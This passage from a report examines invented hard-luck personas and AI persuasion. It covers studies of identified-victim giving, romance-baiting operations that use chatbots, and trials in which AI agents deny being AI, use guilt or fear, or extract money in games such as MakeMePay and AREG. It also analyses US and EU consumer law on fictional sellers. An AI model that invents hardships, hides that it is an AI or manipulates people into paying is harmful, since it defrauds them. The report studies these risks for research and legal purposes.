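A donor may also give because she thinks her gift will solve the problem. Saving six patients can seem less worthwhile when a hundred need help than when only those six do. Erlandsson tested seven influences on helping in ten studies with 9,187 participants, and found that the proportion saved was the easiest for people to judge when they saw only one project. Lake reports that donors give more when their gift is more likely to push a campaign over its target. Mira's $18,000 operation provides a target, and her invented aunt can tell each donor that the family has nearly reached it.

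Whether donors see other victims also matters. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, found that people gave more to one child than to a group when they saw only one of the two appeals, as donors do when a post shows only Mira. When people saw both together, the difference disappeared, and those who had to choose tended to choose the group. Erlandsson's participants also did not prefer saving fewer identified patients over more unidentified ones.

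Some simpler tactics have better evidence. According to Lake, asking people directly raises more money, and so does matched funding, in which a sponsor adds to each gift. Asking donors what they would give to help one person before they decide how many to help has also held up in replications. A swindler can use all three, and can promise a match without a real sponsor. Small requests may also help, but these experiments can't show it because most of them gave people only a few dollars to donate.

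A reply from the victim could matter more than her photograph. Small and Loewenstein describe earlier money-sharing games in which people gave more when they communicated with the recipient. In another game, players gave more after only seeing each other in silence. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023) describes an experiment in which 211 people shared money with partners whose faces were either clear or blurred by a filter, and gave less to the blurred ones. The evidence was much weaker for gifts to the UN's World Food Programme, where the difference appeared only when the same people saw both kinds of picture. Contact may therefore help the person on the other side of the exchange more than it helps a distant cause. An AI agent can provide that contact by answering every donor as Mira's aunt, but the games involved real people, so trials with AI persuaders are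 a better test.

### Does teaching people about the effect help?

Small and colleagues also tested whether teaching people about the bias would reduce it. Before seeing the letter from Save the Children, half of the 121 participants in the first study read a short lesson, which said that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics and gave Baby Jessica as an example. The lesson narrowed the gap between the two appeals by reducing the average gift to the girl from $2.83 to $1.36. The average gift in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it.

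Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint to give less to the girl. To check, the researchers gave 99 other people one of two versions, which said either that people give more to specific victims or that they give less to statistical ones. The wording made no detectable difference. Other ways of making people think also reduced giving. When the letter contained both the girl and the figures, the average gift was $1.43, compared with $2.38 for the girl alone. People who had just done arithmetic gave her $1.19, while those who had just answered questions about their feelings gave $2.34. The researchers wrote that insight "seems to breed callousness" in this situation.

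A public campaign against AI orphans could do similar damage if it taught people to distrust pity. Fewer people would pay Mira's aunt, but fewer might also pay for a real child's treatment, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the money saved would go to a better cause. It would be safer to teach people to check facts, for example by looking up the clinic, as the Florida family did before paying for their lost dog's surgery. Whoever runs such a campaign should also measure donations to honest appeals, since a fall in donations to fraudsters could be part of a general fall in donations.

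The evidence for this danger is weak. The lesson was about inconsistent giving, not fraud, and participants decided what to give within minutes of reading it. The result also depends on the disputed effect, because a lesson can't reduce the extra giving to a named child if people don't give extra in the first place.

### What the dispute means for the law

Consumer law generally treats a false claim as deceptive only if it is material. The lie about Mira could be material even if a table of statistics would have raised just as much, because a court would have to consider what donors would have done had they known that there was no child. They would hardly have sent $40,000 to an anonymous man for his own use. A seller or fundraiser might cite the failed replications to argue that an invented face affects nobody's choice and so isn't material, but the experiments measure whether people give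 more to a named child than to unnamed children when they believe that all of them exist.

The dispute matters more when the need is real and only the details are false. Suppose a clinic tells a patient's true story but protects her privacy with a different name and an AI-generated face. The clinic can argue that the substitution changed nobody's decision if identifying a victim adds nothing to donations, but the face may be material if identification adds a lot. However, average effects are a poor guide to a single gift. When Grace's chat agent told a donor that her daughter had started school, the best evidence of whether this mattered would be the chat log, which records what the donor asked just before she gave $50.

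## How well do AI agents persuade people to pay?

The experiments on named victims used letters, so donors couldn't ask questions. An AI agent can answer them, and several recent trials have tested this. In text chats, AI has raised more money for a real charity than professional fundraisers did, but the sums were tiny and came out of bonuses that the researchers had just offered. There is much less evidence about larger payments, or about agents that invent a hardship of their own.

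### How romance-baiting works

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in South-East Asia, as well as five victims, between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers met the insiders through charities, survivor networks and earlier contacts, so these insiders may not be typical.

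Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into a hook, a line and a sinker. During the hook, operators send mass messages, such as texts that seem to have reached a wrong number. They ask people about their jobs, families and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply. During the line, which lasts weeks or months, operators write to the remaining targets every day, posing as someone attractive and well-off. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details and she would seem not to need their money.

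Senior staff take over for the final stage, the sinker, and lead the victim to a fake investment site. The site displays early profits and often lets the victim withdraw some money, which makes a larger payment feel safe. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the fraudsters invent fees or freeze the account. Unlike Mira's desperate aunt, this persona seems to be offering money, but both depend on someone answering messages patiently, which takes a lot of labour.

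In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and line stages, largely from scripts. From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described experiments with more automation, such as software that helps one worker hold several conversations at once. The researchers heard of no operation in which a model handled the whole line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that using the models still cost more than using trafficked workers.

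Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as those fees fall, but they think people will keep control of the sinker, the step that extracts the money. Fraudsters are least willing to hand this step over to software because it is short, it calls for improvisation, and a mistake can waste weeks of work.

### A week with a false friend

The same researchers tested whether an agent could build trust as well as a person can. They recruited volunteers around a university for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 completed it. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now well out of date.

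The agent's software split long replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, went offline at night and restarted lapsed conversations. The researchers had instructed the agent to deny being an AI. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties. Both the agent and the humans followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, but limited the relationship to friendship.

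At the end of the week, participants filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The average score was higher for the agent (p = 0.007, meaning chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 1,000 if the partners were equal). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, and for reliability it was small enough that chance could explain it. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

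On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The agent persuaded 10 participants (46%) and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%). With so few people, the strength of this result depends on how many installed both apps. Chance would produce a gap this wide about 3 times in 100 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, and about 18 times in 100 if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, so some participants may have preferred the agent's productivity tool to the human partner's puzzle game.

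The human partners were also not much like real scammers, who have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas, so beating them doesn't show that an agent would beat a professional. On the other hand, participants from a university probably know more about technology than fraudsters' usual targets, and they were still deceived. Some suspected that the agent was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. The content filters the researchers tried on similar conversations missed the fraud because the messages were merely friendly.

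The main weakness is that participants were asked to install a free app, which takes a moment, costs nothing and is easy to undo. They also knew they were in a study and may have assumed it could not hurt them. A person about to send her savings has far more reason to stop, ask a relative or search for the company's name, and her bank may question the transfer. Installing the app does resemble one step in the real fraud, in which victims start using an investment platform before they lose money on it. But Gressel and colleagues warn against reading the 46% as a prediction of financial loss.

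### Real money for real charities

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an AI and professional fundraisers persuaded people to donate small amounts of real money. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to compete with Claude Opus 4.6 at raising money for the same charity. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with a canvasser or the model, without knowing which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

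The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. With 2,888 participants, chance does not plausibly explain the gap. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The conditions may have favoured the model, because canvassers are used to talking rather than typing and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated. This fading matters to a charity that wants regular donors, but it hardly matters to a swindler, who has already been paid by then.

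The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation achieves, not to arouse pity. Their experiments on political opinions suggest why it might do well. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly in those experiments, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models were no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones. If the same is true of donations, an operator would lose little by letting his agent invent facts.

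But facts may matter less when the aim is to make someone act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, then offered those people the chance to donate part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, a persuasive chat increased the average donation by 8 pence, or 4.9% of the bonus. This increase was much smaller than in the Save the Children trial, perhaps because the models asked for a signature rather than a donation.

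The second experiment compared eight strategies for winning signatures, including vivid emotional appeals, asking people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. All eight raised the share who signed, by between 16 and 24 percentage points. A mixture of everything did best. Information about the issue did worst, although it was among the best at changing opinions. Emotional appeals thus seem to be one of several methods that work. The chats also changed the behaviour of people who already supported the cause more than that of other people. If donations follow the same pattern, Grace's agent, which writes to a charity's past donors, has a more promising audience than Mira's aunt.

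In Google DeepMind's trials of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues found a weaker effect on giving. Participants in the United States, Britain and India either discussed public policy with the model or read a set of cards about it. They could then donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the American version, to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. The share who donated was 14.7% when the model was instructed to manipulate them, 14.6% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and 12.1% when they only read the cards. These differences were not statistically significant. The cards also argued for one side, so the trial did not compare the model with an absence of persuasion, and the model argued about policy rather than asking for money.

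When instructed to manipulate, the model used tactics such as guilt, fear and blaming outsiders in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without such instructions, but this did not increase donations. People were less likely to change their minds or act when it appealed to guilt or fear. Guilt may not have caused this, because a model might resort to it only once someone is resisting. Still, the result gives a swindler little reason to write a manipulative script. Telling an agent only to raise as much as it can, as the man behind Mira did, may be enough.

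AI may have no effect on giving when nobody has told it to ask for money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, knowing it was an AI. It had instructions to advise, not persuade. These participants pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after advice from another participant and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain these differences. When the researchers gave the model the same choice, it gave the whole prize to charity in all 20 attempts. It didn't always suggest a sum in conversation, but when it did, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. Fluent conversation alone didn't increase pledges, so the goal that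 an operator sets probably matters a good deal.

### Investments and purchases

People lose money to romance-baiting through investments and to ghost stores through purchases, not gifts. In the financial part of the Google DeepMind trials, Gemini 3 Pro promoted one of two imaginary funds, and participants could then stake a small extra bonus on the strategy they had chosen. About 62% did so after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate and 60% after talking to it without them, compared with 52% after reading cards, a statistically significant difference. Investors may be easier to persuade than donors because they expect to get money back, and romance-baiting depends on the same expectation.

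In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to an AI agent that promoted such books. Most people in the second group did not notice the steering. This shows that an agent can redirect a choice between similar goods, but these people had already decided to take a book, whereas Henrik's agent has to persuade someone to spend $89 on a bag she may not need.

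*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an earlier trial with 233 people that also covered financial decisions. Participants who talked to a manipulative agent were more likely to move towards harmful options than those who talked to a neutral one. The trial measured preferences, which are weaker evidence than payments.

Set side by side, the trials that involved money suggest that effects depend heavily on the AI's task:

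| What people could do with the money | The AI's task | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Save the Children | Win donations | £1 bonus | 21.3p more than the control group; canvassers won 6.6p more |
| Give to a petition's sponsor | Win signatures | £0.50 to £4 bonus | 8p more than the control group |
| Give to an invented campaign group | Argue about a policy | $3 bonus, or a local equivalent | About 15% gave; 12% after reading cards |
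| Stake it on an investment strategy | Promote a fund | $1 extra bonus, or a local equivalent | 60–62% staked; 52% after reading cards |
| Share it with a malaria charity | Give advice | £97 lottery prize | £25.80 pledged; £30.40 without advice |

The AI did not claim to be poor, ill or bereaved in any of these trials. Participants were also deciding what to do with a windfall, which they may give up more easily than their wages. The results probably underestimate how well a long relationship or a moving lie can persuade people to pay, and overestimate how readily people pay with their own money, but the trials don't show which error is larger.

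### Models that beg from other models

Testing on people is slow and costly, and ethics boards won't let researchers steal from participants. Some developers have therefore used games in which one AI model tries to get pretend money from another. The best known is OpenAI's MakeMePay. Inspect, the British government's open-source testing software, has a version called *Make Me Pay*, whose documentation explains the game.

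The tester gives one model the role of a con artist, and a second model, the "mark", the role of someone who has just received $100. The two exchange messages for up to 15 turns by default, and the mark can donate any part of the $100, or nothing. The software records how often the con artist received a donation and how much it collected. The tester can also make the mark balanced (careful with money), guarded (warned that the other party will try to deceive it), or generous (eager to give the money away as soon as possible). The score therefore depends partly on the instructions to the mark.

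OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the result that made the game widely known. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 played the con artist 1,000 times against GPT-4o and received a payment in 57% of the games, more than any other model OpenAI tested. OpenAI's deep research system got paid less often but collected the largest share of the available money, 21%. GPT-4.5 had developed a tactic of asking for very little, saying "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." The model is now only of historical interest, but it worked out this appeal to sympathy by itself.

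The score is weak evidence of how well a model would persuade people to pay. The mark can't spend the $100 on anything, so it gives up nothing by donating. Developers also train such models to be agreeable and to play along with a scene, which may make the mark more willing to donate than a person would be. GPT-4o is the mark in all 1,000 games, so a phrase that happens to work on it will raise the score every time, although the phrase might fail with most people, who differ from one another and have heard such pleas before. To show that the score predicts success with people, researchers would have to check whether human trials rank several models in the same order as the game does. The petition study gives some reason to doubt that they would. Its most successful methods for changing people's opinions were not the most successful at getting signatures, and a pretend payment by software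 is further from a real payment than a person's opinion is.

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) tested eight models in an Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, in which one model asks for money and another guards it. Each model played both roles, across 280 games of up to ten turns. The asker played a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, because a model may refuse an openly criminal role. The guard played a savvy consumer who had won $100 in a lottery, and a third model decided when money had changed hands. Guarding proved easier than asking. GPT-5.2 gave nothing in 65.7% of its games as guard, while the weakest guard, the older Mixtral 8×7B, gave nothing in only 5.7%. A model's skill at asking did not reliably predict its skill at guarding.

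Gradual requests worked best. Askers who got at least three separate commitments took 61.4% of the money on average, compared with 22.2% for those who made a single request. The comparison is partly circular, because an asker counts as gradual only after succeeding three times. But GPT-4.5 also did well with small requests, and leading people from small commitments to larger ones was among the more effective ways to get petition signatures.

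Asking for proof was the best defence in AREG. Guards that asked for it tended to keep more money, while those that refused outright tended to keep slightly less, perhaps because refusals were more common in games where the asker kept pushing. This defence is of limited use to people, because an AI agent could forge hospital papers on request. Proof helps only if someone checks it independently, as the lost dog's owners did when they looked up the clinic.

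The timing in AREG also differs from that of real fraud. More than half of the commitments came in the first three turns, and a guard that had given nothing by the fifth turn rarely gave anything later. In romance-baiting, scammers talk with the victim for weeks before the first payment.

### Who still runs these tests?

OpenAI said in the GPT-4.5 document that it was reconsidering how it tests persuasion. It explained that real influence depends on more than persuasive writing, including how and how often the content reaches people, and that the operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Anyone can still run Inspect's version of MakeMePay. A related game, MakeMeSay, in which one model tricks another into saying a secret word, seems to have fallen out of use. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a web page that tracks such scores, shows no new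 results for 13 months.

Google DeepMind has moved to trials with people and included results on manipulation in the document it published with Gemini 3 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both the Save the Children trial and the petition study. Trials with people are better tests than the games, but they take longer, and developers have since released newer models than the ones tested.

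Other researchers test whether a model will try to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for plainly harmful things, such as joining extremist groups. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A low rate on this test is weak evidence that a model would refuse to write sympathy appeals, because a request to write as a sick child's aunt doesn't look extreme. Sakhawat and Sadab got every model in their game to ask for money by calling it a fundraiser.

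### Text, voice and video

All the AI persuaders in these trials communicated by text. Gressel and colleagues banned calls, voice notes and video from their WhatsApp study, and Google DeepMind's paper and the paper on the Save the Children trial both leave speech and video to future research. The finding that AI can raise more than professional fundraisers therefore applies to typed conversations involving small sums, and may not hold on the telephone.

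An agent might lose some of its advantage on a phone call. In the political experiments, its lead came from producing far more words than a person can type, and a caller can't talk several times faster than normal without sounding strange. But a caller can cry or let its voice break, which may help a plea for a sick child more than an argument about policy. The evidence on video is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

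Fraudsters evidently think that video is worth the effort. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI mentioned synthetic faces or voices, for example in brief video calls where a worker appears with the persona's face to convince the victim that the persona is real. These calls mainly ease doubts that might otherwise end the conversation. The insiders described what they did but not how well it worked, so it is unknown how many more victims pay because of the calls.

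## Is a false hard-luck story already illegal when it sells something?

A trader who invents a hardship to sell goods already breaks consumer law in the United States and the European Union, whether a person or an AI system made up the story. The law is less settled when the seller states nothing false and relies on the buyer's pity or guilt. EU law forbids some of that pressure, while US law permits most of it.

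### The American tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can sue under it, but every state has a similar statute, and most of these let cheated customers sue as well.

Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC proves deception by showing that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who believed the claim. If a seller targets a particular group, such as elderly people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

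The company behind Henrik, the fictional leatherworker who is closing his workshop, plainly makes false claims. Its listing says that he sewed every bag by hand, and his farewell letter says that arthritis is forcing him to stop. Nothing on the site hints that Henrik is fictional, and he has an age, an illness and an email address from which he answers questions. This makes it harder for the company to argue that reasonable people know advertisers use made-up characters, an argument that may excuse a cartoon chef on a soup tin. A disclaimer might not have protected the company, because the FTC doesn't accept small print as a cure for a false headline. The disclaimer at the bottom of the advert for Nola Rene's sweaters would have the same weakness.

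Materiality is easy to show for the hand-sewing claim because it describes how the bag was made. The claim about Henrik's arthritis doesn't describe the bag, but the FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that sellers don't usually pay to publicise things they think buyers don't care about. The seller can try to rebut the presumption, but evidence like Denny Svehla's tip to the supposedly retiring cap-maker would defeat the attempt. The company's own records might be even better evidence. If it tested the page with and without the farewell letter and kept the version that sold more bags, it has measured how much the letter affects buyers' choices.

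The AI portrait may or may not be material, depending on whether it serves as proof. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a television advert in which shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it clean. The "sandpaper" was really sand on plexiglass. The Court held that this was deceptive even if the cream could shave real sandpaper, because viewers thought they were watching proof. But it saw nothing wrong with using mashed potato in place of ice cream that would melt under studio lights, provided the potato wasn't offered as proof of anything. By that reasoning, a shy but real leatherworker could probably put an AI-generated face beside a truthful account of his work, whereas Henrik's face helps persuade buyers that he exists.

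The FTC doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to deceive, since Section 5 exists to protect buyers rather than to punish sellers. This matters when an AI agent writes to customers, because it may make claims that nobody at the company has read. Suppose the agent falsely tells a buyer that Henrik finished her bag the night before an operation on his hands. The company would probably be responsible for that claim, even though no employee made it up. What the company knew matters more for fines, and prosecutors must prove intent to convict anyone of fraud.

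Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Henrik's customers pay about $64 more than similar bags cost, a modest loss, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people counts as substantial. Buyers can't easily avoid the loss when the company hides the facts that would have warned them. The lie has no offsetting benefit, since the company could sell the same bags honestly. The FTC would rarely need this argument against Henrik, because deception is simpler to prove.

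Two FTC rules issued in 2024 cover similar lies, and breaking either can bring civil penalties, which a first breach of Section 5 normally doesn't. One rule forbids impersonating a business. It would help against the sellers who posed as Deanna Newman's real jewellery shop, but probably not against Henrik's company, since there is no real Henrik to impersonate. The other rule forbids testimonials from customers who don't exist.

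### Does it matter that the bag arrived?

Henrik's company has delivered every bag, and the listing described the leather and measurements correctly, so the company could argue that its customers got what they paid for.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *FTC v. Royal Milling* (1933). The companies blended flour bought from others, but their names suggested that they ground the grain themselves. The Court held that people have a right to buy from the kind of maker they prefer, and that a seller doesn't satisfy that right by supplying something equally good from elsewhere. A year later, in a case about lumber sold under the wrong name, it added that buyers may choose "by caprice or by fashion or perhaps by ignorance", all of which are weaker reasons than wanting to help an old man in his last months of work.

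Customers may be owed a full refund even if they received the product. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), a company that had exaggerated how well its heat detectors protected people from fires wanted the detectors' value deducted from what it owed. A federal appeals court compared its customers to people who buy rhinestones sold as diamonds, who should be able to get all their money back because the lie affected their decision to buy at all. On that view, Henrik's customers could claim the full $89 if they return their bags, not just the $64 they overpaid.

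Even in criminal law, the argument is weaker than it used to be. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor who had won painting work by lying about using a disadvantaged supplier. The Court held that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money can be guilty of fraud even if he didn't mean to cause a financial loss. A prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at Henrik's company lied knowingly, but the company's invoices from the factory would make that fairly easy.

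### Dating sites that invented admirers

American courts don't seem to have ruled yet on an AI-generated craftsman. The closest precedents are two FTC cases against dating sites that invented people to get customers to pay.

In its first case against an online dating service, the FTC (2014) sued JDI Dating, an English company with 18 websites, and its owner, William Mark Thomas. New users could create a profile for free and soon received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, but they had to buy a membership, at $10 to $30 a month, to reply. Almost all the messages came from what the company called "Virtual Cupids", computer-generated profiles with photographs and personal details. One was HeidiHi from Arlington Heights, who supposedly loved sporting events and time with her family. According to the FTC, the only sign that she was fake was a tiny "VC" logo, which JDI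 explained only in its terms and conditions.

The complaint alleged that JDI misrepresented who was sending the messages and renewed subscriptions without properly telling people, and that the renewals violated both Section 5 and a federal law on recurring online charges. The defendants agreed to an order that forbade them to misrepresent material facts about any product or service. It required them to tell potential members clearly that they would get messages from virtual profiles, which weren't real people. They also had to state renewal terms clearly, get consent before charging, let people cancel easily and pay $616,165 in redress. The order did not ban Virtual Cupids, so JDI could have kept them if it disclosed them. The payment covered both the fake admirers and the unwanted renewals, so it doesn't show how much redress either would have brought alone.

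In December 2016, the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia took action against the operators of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The complaint alleged that until August 2014 the operators had used fake profiles of women, which they called "engager profiles", to turn users into paying members. Most of the other charges concerned data. Hackers had exposed the details of 36 million users in 2015, and the complaint alleged that the operators had weak security, displayed a security award they had never received, and kept information about users who had paid to have their profiles erased.

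The order in that case barred further misrepresentations and required a data-security programme with regular outside assessments. The FTC's part of the settlement was an $8.75 million judgment. Because of their finances, the companies had to pay only $828,500 of it, with the rest due if they had lied about those finances. They paid the states another $828,500. As in JDI's case, nobody can say how much of the money was for the invented women.

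Neither settlement decided whether the profiles were illegal. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, and a settlement ends the case before a judge has weighed the evidence. Once a judge signs the agreed order, it binds the defendants but not other companies or later courts. The cases do show what the FTC considers deceptive, so a company that copies JDI would have little reason to be surprised by a complaint.

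Henrik's company could also point out that its customers got a bag they can use, whereas JDI's customers were paying to reply to HeidiHi and, without her, got almost nothing they wanted. This difference makes materiality easier to prove against JDI, though *Royal Milling* suggests that it doesn't excuse Henrik's company.

### Can a competitor sue?

The Lanham Act, a federal statute, lets a company sue if it loses sales because of a rival's false advertising, but it doesn't let deceived consumers sue. The mobile-games company Skillz sued a rival, Papaya Gaming, under the act for using bots in cash games that Papaya advertised as fair and skill-based. In October 2025 a federal court in New York ruled that the case had to go to trial.

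404 Media describes a false-advertising case closer to AI personas. In February 2026 the supplement maker Humann sued Ambrosia Brands, which sells beetroot products under the Rosabella name. Humann alleges that Ambrosia was behind hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and adverts, many featuring AI-generated "doctors" who exaggerated what beetroot can do. According to the lawsuit, Ambrosia coached the videos' creators in a private Discord channel, and the creators earned a commission when viewers bought through their links. Humann, which sells its own beet product, says that false claims undermine public confidence in all beet products.

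Ambrosia argues that Humann has alleged no facts plausibly showing that Ambrosia induced or contributed to what these creators did. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts for promotion, although its founder says in a recruiting video that it paid creators more than $400,000 in one month. If the court accepts Ambrosia's argument, it may never have to decide whether an invented doctor is deceptive. 404 Media reported no ruling, and there appears to have been none by early December 2026.

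The doctors appeal to authority rather than pity, and false health claims are a more familiar legal problem than false claims about a seller's troubles. But both kinds of pitch use the same tools. In a tutorial, one creator of Rosabella videos scrolls through his saved AI voices, which include "Sad Black Woman in Car".

Competitors may be the most useful plaintiffs against ghost stores whose goods are tolerable. Satisfied customers rarely complain, but a real leatherworker who loses sales to Henrik has good reason to. Newman, whose shop in Ontario received bad reviews meant for the impostors, had an even clearer injury, but she would have had trouble finding someone to sue.

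### Europe's ban on pleading for a livelihood

The EU's main law on such selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005). It covers traders based outside the EU if they target consumers there, so Henrik's company can't avoid it by registering elsewhere. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances (31 in the original version), and an authority doesn't have to prove that these affected anyone's decision.

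Point 15 bans a trader from claiming to be about to cease trading or move premises when he isn't. This covers Henrik's farewell letter and most of the ghost stores that reporters have found. The ban should apply even if the website really will close and the company plans to reopen next month as another shop in another town, because the trader is the company behind the website, and it has no plan to stop trading. If the shop adds a false deadline to hurry buyers, it also breaks point 7.

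Point 30 bans "explicitly informing" a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. Unlike some other entries, it contains no word such as "falsely", so it applies even when the trader is telling the truth. It is listed as an aggressive practice rather than a misleading one. The likely reason is that such a statement makes the consumer feel responsible for a stranger's job, which has nothing to do with whether the consumer needs the product.

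The words "explicitly informing" make the ban narrow. Aliyah, the weeping AI persona, only asked viewers to watch her video and left them to infer that they should buy a belt buckle. The ban doesn't cover Henrik either, because he is retiring whether or not anyone buys his bags. It also leaves out hardships other than a threat to the seller's job, so a seller could say that his daughter won't get her operation unless he sells 50 cardigans. Nor does it cover a companion chatbot such as Leo, which has no job to lose.

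Point 30 can therefore catch an honest bookseller who tells customers that she will lose her shop unless they buy, yet miss a fraudster whose false story avoids that claim. One can defend the rule as clear and easy to follow, and a truthful bookseller can still announce that she is closing. But it is a poor model for a general ban on sympathy appeals because it covers only one kind of hardship.

### Misleading and aggressive practices

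An authority that can't use the list has to rely on the Directive's general tests. To be misleading, a practice must contain false information about one of several specified matters, or deceive about one through its overall presentation. It must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision he would not otherwise have made. The specified matters include how and where a product was made, who the trader is, and the trader's motives for the sale. Motives fit hard-luck stories unusually well. Henrik's supposed reason for selling is a motive, so a court would not have to treat his arthritis as a fact about the product.

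As in the United States, the authority doesn't have to prove intent. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for his billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that wrong information given to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. The ruling could matter a great deal for AI agents, because they may tell each customer something different.

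EU law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so sellers can argue that no sensible person would believe a tearful stranger on TikTok. The Court of Justice made this argument harder in *Compass Banca* (2024) by accepting that even such a consumer's decisions may be impaired by limits such as cognitive biases. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could foresee this, a court considers its effect on that group rather than on the average consumer.

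A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and so leads to a different decision. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure. The court considers factors such as persistence, timing and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Undue influence would be hard to show in Henrik's case, since he has no power over someone who can close the page. A companion such as Leo may have such power over a lonely user, though a court would have to decide whether emotional attachment is enough.

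The United Kingdom implemented the Directive while it was an EU member and has since replaced that law with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the relevant part of which took effect in April 2025. The Act keeps the bans on false closing-down claims and on telling consumers that the trader's livelihood depends on their buying. Under the Act, people can also count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, and the test for misleading claims covers anything relevant to the consumer's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. This makes it much better able to act against the invented boutiques that Which? found, provided it can identify their owners.

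### Falsehood and pressure

An American regulator who wants to stop a hard-luck story usually has to find something false in it. A European regulator can also act against the pressure that a seller applies, sometimes when every word is true. The difference shows up when small details of a sale change:

| Sales appeal | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
|---|---|---|
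| An invented craftsman says that he is closing down | Deceptive | Banned outright |
| An invented craftsman weeps because nobody buys | Deceptive | Misleading if likely to change the decision |
| A real craftsman truthfully says that he is closing down | Lawful | Lawful |
| A real craftsman truthfully says that he will lose his livelihood unless the customer buys | Normally lawful | Banned outright |
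| A disclosed AI companion says that it will be lonely without a paid gift | Unsettled | Unsettled, and possibly aggressive |

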